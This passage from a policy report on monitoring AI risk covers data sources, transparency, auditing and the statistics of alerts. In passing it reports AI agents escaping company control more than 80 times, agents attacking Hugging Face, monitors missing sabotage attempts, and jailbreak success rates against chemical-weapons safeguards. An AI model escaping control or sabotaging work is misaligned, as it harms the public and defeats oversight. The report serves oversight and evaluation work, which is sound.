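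Results from a commercial model are harder to reproduce because the seller may revise past values without publishing the old ones, and customers may lose access when their subscription ends. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis give similar estimates of TSMC's wafer output, but outsiders can trace only Epoch AI's back to its assumptions. A government that pays for commercial data should negotiate the right to keep dated copies and to show them to independent reviewers.

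### Should evidence about risk be public?

AI companies have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Details of a new training method can help a rival, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's assessment, and details of a monitoring system's weaknesses can help an attacker. Confidentiality can also encourage honesty. American pilots report mistakes to a confidential NASA system partly because it protects their identity. After OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control, the number appeared in a lawsuit against it, and other companies may now be more reluctant to volunteer similar figures.

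Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that too little evidence exists for confidential checking to work. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so readers can judge the conclusions.

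Openness would also help companies learn from one another, because legal and social obstacles make it difficult for competitors to share information privately. Cotra says researchers at AI companies already read rivals' safety reports but rarely find enough detail to copy a practice. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development, could also contribute. Published evidence would make it easier to recognise evaluators who are too friendly to the companies.

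Cotra works at METR, which would gain influence if outside investigations became standard, although she writes in a personal capacity. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

The two sides disagree less about incident counts than about technical details. Knowing that a company lost control of its agents 80 times helps the public judge how well the company contains them, without helping a rival train a better model or an attacker break in. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a working exploit or a training method. For evidence between these extremes, a company could publish a summary figure and withhold the details. For example, it could report the share of sabotage attempts its monitor catches without releasing the attempts the monitor missed. Fear of lawsuits is a separate problem,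 which lawmakers could reduce by limiting how courts may use incident reports that companies file promptly.

### Aggregates, delays and auditors

Publishing industry totals instead of company figures protects secrets poorly when there are few companies. Suppose three developers use 60, 35 and 5 units of compute to automate research, and a regulator publishes the total of 100. The second developer can subtract its own 35 and learn that the other two use 65. If it knows that the third is small, it can estimate the first developer's 60 to within about 8%. To prevent this, statistical offices withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure too closely, for example to within 10%.

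Industry totals can also hide a concentration of incidents at one company. Ten incidents across five developers could mean two at each or ten at one. The total may also rise because a sixth developer starts to report, even if nothing changes at the other five. Publishing the number of companies behind each total would solve this second problem. Industry totals are therefore reasonable for tracking compute but poor for tracking containment failures.

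Delayed publication protects secrets that lose value quickly. If a quantity doubles every four months, a figure published six months late is about a third of the current value. Forecasters can correct for steady growth, but they would learn of a sudden acceleration six months after it began. Delayed figures are still very useful for checking old nowcasts. A regulator could receive data immediately and publish them after six months, with an exception for changes above a threshold set in advance.

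Auditors can examine secret data without publishing them. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The November recommendations would add licences that the state could revoke. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The recommendations therefore suggest officials might assign auditors to companies, so that a company can't pick a lenient one.

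An auditor's independence doesn't help much if the company controls what the auditor may examine. For their August report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The report reveals a lot about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI could have stopped them earlier.

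Even a well-run audit may give a forecaster only a yearly finding that a company complied. Auditors would help forecasters more by certifying a few figures every quarter, such as the number of containment failures and the share of compute that AI agents use, along with an error range and a list of what they were not allowed to see.

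## Combining sources into a continuous monitor

Until auditors certify regular figures, outsiders have to estimate current AI risk from partial public data. A *continuous monitor* updates this estimate on a schedule, using each new batch of data, and alerts someone when the estimate passes a limit chosen beforehand. Interpreting the data is harder than collecting it, because sources that look separate often copy one another and a monitor with many indicators will often raise false alarms.

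### From a satellite image to a decision

A hypothetical safety institute wants to start preparing tests for a larger generation of AI models once a single data centre exceeds 2 million H100-equivalents. Every Monday, its software downloads Epoch AI's database and saves a dated, unchanged copy.

The newest image of the largest site is 14 weeks old and shows 1,300 megawatts of IT power. At 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is 1.56 million H100-equivalents. The largest site's compute has been doubling every seven months, so correcting for the delay adds about 37% and gives 2.14 million.

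That nowcast needs an interval. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the capacity estimate is within a factor of 1.4 and an 80% chance that the growth correction is within a factor of 1.2. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine as

$$\sqrt{(\ln 1.4)^2 + (\ln 1.2)^2} = 0.38$$

which is a factor of 1.47. The 80% interval therefore runs from 1.46 million to 3.13 million. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 59% chance that the site has passed 2 million.

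Whether this triggers an alert depends on how sure the institute wants to be. A rule that requires a 50% chance triggers one now, while one that requires 90% does so only when the central estimate reaches 2.93 million, about three months later at the current pace. Preparing tests too early does little harm, so 50% is reasonable here, but a government that planned to restrict exports would want more certainty.

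The alert goes to a named analyst, who has five working days to check whether a typing error or a change of method explains it and then recommend what to do. She records the vintage, the probability, the decision and, once it is known, the true value, so that the institute can score its probabilities. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 59% forecast that the site had passed 2 million scores 0.17 if it had and 0.35 if it hadn't. If the average score over many alerts stays above 0.25, the monitor is doing worse than it would by always answering 50%.

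### When agreement means nothing

Analysts often treat agreement between sources as confirmation. How much it confirms depends on whether the sources can be wrong separately. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and evidence changes them by multiplication:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L_1 \times L_2$$

Here $L_1$ is how many times more likely the first signal is if the claim is true than if it is false, and $L_2$ is the same ratio for the second signal, given that the first has appeared.

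An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a developer is about to train a much larger model. Two independent signals, such as a building permit and a jump in chip deliveries, each triple the odds, bringing them to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second signal repeats the first, its likelihood ratio $L_2$ is 1, so the odds rise only to 3 to 9, or 25%.

Partial copying does almost as much damage. Suppose each signal appears 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, but half the time the second source copies the first. Once the first signal has appeared, the second follows 80% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The second signal therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.33, raising the chance that the claim is true from 25% to 31%.

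Public dashboards on AI compute often reuse one another's data. Globaia's *The Build-out* charts 86 data centres, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* shows 96 that are running or under construction, and Epoch AI's own list had 99 at the end of November. All three counts come from Epoch AI's database, taken on different dates. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* calculates each country's share of training compute from Epoch AI's file of models. GDELT Cloud, a commercial data service, includes Epoch AI's chip-sales figures in two of its subscription plans, though Epoch AI publishes them for free. All of these publishers credit Epoch AI, and its licence allows the reuse, but agreement among them doesn't confirm the figures because they share a source.

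A copy can also lose information. The GDELT Cloud feed has fields for compute, chip numbers, power and date, but none for an interval, and it supplies only the latest figure for each chip designer. Globaia draws straight lines between observations that may be months apart, but it marks the dates when someone looked at a site. Other dashboards should mark these dates too.

Dependence between indicators can be hard to spot when they start from different evidence. Epoch AI's site counts start from images and its chip sales figures from company accounts, but its analysts use estimates of who owns which chips to guess the chip type at some sites, so one mistake about ownership can affect both series. A monitor therefore needs to record, for each indicator, who made the original observation and which assumptions went into it.

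If $n$ sources have equally large errors and any two errors have a correlation of $r$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent sources. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two.

### Dependence on one publisher

Outsiders rely heavily on Epoch AI for several kinds of data. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that newly added AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, introduces estimates of chip imports by country, and announces a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Epoch AI lost its funding, public monitoring of compute, chip trade and capabilities would all suffer.

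Epoch AI's independence also has limits. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The episode is a good reason not to rely on one organisation for every indicator, though it doesn't cast doubt on Epoch AI's count of cooling fans.

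### What other public trackers include

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is the tracker closest to a true risk monitor. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four AI models estimate the probability of various disasters, and the dashboard shows the median. On 10 September, the median probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. Human experts who answered a similar question in May and June gave 2% by 2050.

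Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts every week from four AI models, each of which does its own web research. No human panel could keep up that pace. But the forecasts are far from independent, because two of the models at launch came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four can find the same articles. AIRO also chooses its models by their scores on Epoch AI's index.

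Replacing one of the four models can change the headline median. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If the middle two were 5% and 7%, replacing Opus 5 with a model that answered 8% would raise the median from 6% to 7.25% without any change in the world. AIRO publishes each model's forecast separately, so a careful reader can spot when this happens.

AIRO also links risk to capabilities. Each model's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose when the estimate was conditioned on the best score on Epoch AI's index six months later being at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. For the group, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. This link is useful for choosing what to monitor, but it describes only the models' forecasts, and nobody can check forecasts for 2050 in time to correct them.

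Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures safeguards and behaviour. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, and covers nine risk areas, including chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private, logs its changes and lets others reuse the results. In its tests, individual attempts to break through the chemical-weapons safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At a 1.4% success rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. These scores don't measure whether the model's answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

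*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool that joins MIT's records of AI risks, incidents, governance documents and safeguards. The tool can help an official find rules that address a particular kind of harm, but none of these records measures compute or capabilities. AIAIAI.FYI's map supplements Epoch AI's sites with its own hand-checked list of eight projects that people contested, blocked or cancelled.

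Some "live" displays contain no live data. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* shows investment growing by $38,235 every second. The rate is based on the assumption that private funding and four companies' capital spending continue at the third quarter's pace. Dividing the third-quarter total of about $304 billion by the number of seconds in the fourth quarter gives almost exactly the displayed rate. The ticker will therefore contain no new information until the next funding reports and company accounts come out.

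The assumption of a steady pace is also doubtful. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five large technology companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier, an average increase of more than 20% per quarter. If capital spending grows by 20% in the fourth quarter, that part of the ticker will be about 17% too low.

### How often a monitor cries wolf

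An indicator with a 5% monthly false-alarm rate sounds reliable. With 20 such indicators whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

The monitor would raise 12 false alarms in an average year. If it also caught two real changes, only one alert in seven would be genuine, and the people who receive the alerts might stop reading them.

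False alarms are rarer when indicators are correlated, but more convincing because several indicators go off together. If 20 indicators, each with a 5% monthly false alarm rate, were all copies of one series, only 5% of months would have a false alarm, but all 20 indicators would go off in those months. The monitor should group indicators that share a source and count each group as one indicator.

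Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay detection. To keep the total false-alarm rate near 5%, each of the 20 indicators can have a rate of only 0.25%. If the errors follow a bell curve, this raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations above normal. Suppose a real change shifts an indicator by two standard deviations and each month's error is independent. The chance of detecting the change in a given month falls from 64% to 21% under the stricter threshold, so the average wait rises from 1.6 to 4.8 months.

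Nobody can verify such a low rate from experience either, because at 0.25% a month a single indicator would raise one false alarm every 33 years on average, and most AI data series are only a few years old. The rate also depends on the assumed distribution of errors, and real data often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

The alternative is to keep the looser threshold but wait for confirmation from a second kind of source. Two independent sources with 5% false-alarm rates both give a false alarm in 0.25% of months. If a real change shifts both by two standard deviations, both give an alarm in 41% of months, so the average wait is about two and a half months. That is half the wait with the stricter threshold, for the same false-alarm rate.

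This advantage disappears if the second source is slow. Quarterly accounts that come out four weeks after the quarter ends may take up to four months to confirm a change. If the second source copies the first, the false-alarm rate remains 5%. A monitor can limit the harm from waiting by matching each stage to an action. One signal could be enough to buy a new satellite image, while ordering an inspection would require confirmation.

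Alerts should respond to unexpected values as well as high ones. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a model that predicts how a deployed AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the outcome differs from the prediction, looks for hidden causes and updates itself. A wider monitor can use the same cycle. If the forecast is for TSMC's revenue to grow by 45% to 60%, a reading of 53% needs no alert, although a fixed limit of 50% would trigger one. A reading of 20% should prompt questions. Most of the rest of *CENTRY* doesn't carry over, because it traces risk to a system's data, hardware and models and then restricts their use. That requires visibility into the system and control over it, which national monitors and outside forecasters lack.

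### RAND's plan for a dashboard

Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They propose dashboards of leading indicators that go beyond compute and benchmark scores, with three additions:

- standard measures of how much AI contributes to AI research, such as the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete;
- summaries of developers' own tests against thresholds for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research;
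- where possible, measures of adoption, such as how widely organisations use autonomous agents in critical work.

None of the public trackers above supplies the first or third. Developers hold most of the data for all three, so RAND's plan depends on their cooperation or on new laws. The report suggests that companies start recording the data in standard formats now, even if they keep it private, so they can share it securely later.

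RAND expects such monitoring to resemble quantitative finance, with many statistical models processing fast signals and human analysts adjusting the results. Varied data do require several models. But a risk monitor may go years without a clear test of its models, whereas a trading firm finds out every day whether its models made money. Trusting a complicated model before anyone has scored its predictions would therefore be unwise.

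The report also rates how robust signals are, meaning how consistent and independent they are. It gives compute trends and capital investment a "high" rating and predictions of specific dates a "low" one. It also gives "high" to the general shift towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence, because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all moved in the same direction. That rating seems too generous, because many forecasters read the same compute models and capability charts, and the report warns that shared social networks and incentives can produce correlated errors.

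Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and other milestones without dramatic policy changes, partly because people disagreed about what the milestones meant. Yet they also recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automation of more than half of AI research. The two positions are consistent if crossing a threshold requires a review but people still decide the policy. Governments should set a deadline for that review in advance and publish the decision, because otherwise a threshold may again be crossed without consequences.

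### Which sources to start with

The grades below are judgements from the perspective of an outsider to government and the companies. "Good" means usable as it stands, "fair" means usable with corrections, and "poor" means too weak to support an alert on its own.

| Source | Coverage | Error | Latency | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data-centre database | Fair: about 46% of world AI compute | Fair: most power estimates within a factor of 1.4 | Fair: images may be months old | Fair: outside analysts, but one publisher for many series | Good: free, with calculations |
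| Epoch AI's chip sales | Good: probably over 90% of the world's stock | Fair: typically a factor of 1.5 either way | Fair: follows quarterly accounts | Fair: different evidence, same publisher | Good: free |
| TSMC revenue, South Korean exports | Fair: include most AI chips or their memory, mixed with other goods | Poor as a measure of AI: prices and phones move the totals | Good: 1 to 10 days | Good: separate company and customs records | Good: free |
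| METR's time horizons | Poor: mostly software, and some models missing | Poor: 5 to 66 hours for one model | Fair: weeks after release, if at all | Fair: needs developers' consent for early tests | Good: results are public |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Good: combines many benchmarks | Fair: small faults matter near the top of a test | Good: updates as scores arrive | Fair: partly uses other people's tests | Good: free |
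| Gray Swan's tracker | Fair: several severe risks, public models only | Fair: private tasks and no long record | Good: includes models from recent weeks | Fair: may test its own customers | Good: free results |
| Companies' own figures | Poor: few companies, on topics they choose | Poor: outsiders can rarely check | Fair: irregular | Poor: companies judge themselves | Poor: most stay internal |
| AI Incident Database | Poor: publicised harm only | Fair: editors screen cases but don't test allegations | Poor: some cases take months | Fair: relies heavily on the press | Good: free snapshots |
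| OECD monitor | Fair: publicised harm in many languages | Fair: one event may become two | Good: days after the first report | Fair: draws on the same press | Fair: limits on reusing articles |
| Census survey | Fair: American firms only | Fair: large sample, but two changes of wording | Good: about 18 days | Good: official statistics | Good: free |
| Expert forecasts | Good: can cover almost any question | Poor: experts have underestimated progress | Fair: up to two months for panels | Poor: forecasters read the other sources | Good: free |
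| Incident reports to states | Poor: narrow legal definitions | Fair: companies decide what qualifies | Poor: yearly for the public | Poor: companies report on themselves | Poor: officials only |

Six of these are enough for someone with no paid access. Epoch AI's data-centre database tracks compute, and TSMC's monthly revenue provides a rough, separate check. The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks general ability, and Gray Swan's tracker covers safeguards and dangerous behaviour. Snapshots of the AI Incident Database, corrected for delay, cover harm, and the Census survey covers adoption. The OECD monitor would add speed but little independent evidence. METR's reports are worth reading when they appear, but its time horizons are too uncertain at the upper end to trigger a monthly alert.

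If each of the six sources had a 1% monthly false-alarm rate, the monitor would raise a false alarm about once every year and a half. It would also miss almost everything that happens inside companies before they release a model.

A government could fill some of these gaps by requiring metered electricity readings from large data centres, which would replace estimates based on cooling fans. It could also require companies to report incidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for such reporting.

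Governments can also commission tests that developers haven't seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale AI keeps the data private. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly, so the test can still measure progress.

Separate offices already hold some useful data. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests that authorities within a country share what they collect and simplify their surveys. For example, an energy regulator, a customs service and an AI institute could combine their records on the same data centre. Common definitions would also help. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that the companies behind the White House accord promised to meet regularly to set standards. They could start by agreeing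 on what counts as losing control of an agent, then publish the number of such incidents every quarter.

### Keeping the monitor running

If each of six sources has a 10% chance of closing or changing its method in a given year, there is a 47% chance that at least one will. Each indicator should therefore have a substitute named in advance, even a worse one, and the monitor should flag any reading that is twice as old as normal. Without that flag, the display will keep showing the last value after a source closes, and readers will be unable to tell the closure from a month in which little happened.

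When a publisher changes its method, the data series breaks like the Census survey's did, unless the publisher runs both versions for a while. Suppose the old method gives 100, 110 and 121 over three months and the new one gives 125, 138 and 151. The ratio stays close to 1.25, so it is reasonable to multiply the old values for recent months by 1.25. Without a stable ratio from such an overlap, the monitor should suspend automatic alerts until it has enough new readings to establish what is normal.

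Even when the data are free, a monitor costs money to run because people have to check the data. Twelve false alarms a year, at two working days each, would take 24 days, plus time for investigating real changes and repairing broken downloads. At least two people should know how the system works, so that alerts don't pile up when one of them leaves.

Sarma and colleagues recommend giving groups that test AI systems long-term support instead of one-time grants, and want several kinds of institution to check forecasting models. A monitor should have long-term support too, because a grant that pays for building a dashboard but not for running it over the next five years may leave users with a short data series and no past alerts to judge it by. Funders could also pay a second group to collect a few of the most important numbers independently, starting with those that now come only from Epoch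 AI. A second count of large data centres, for example, would be more useful than another map based on the first count.
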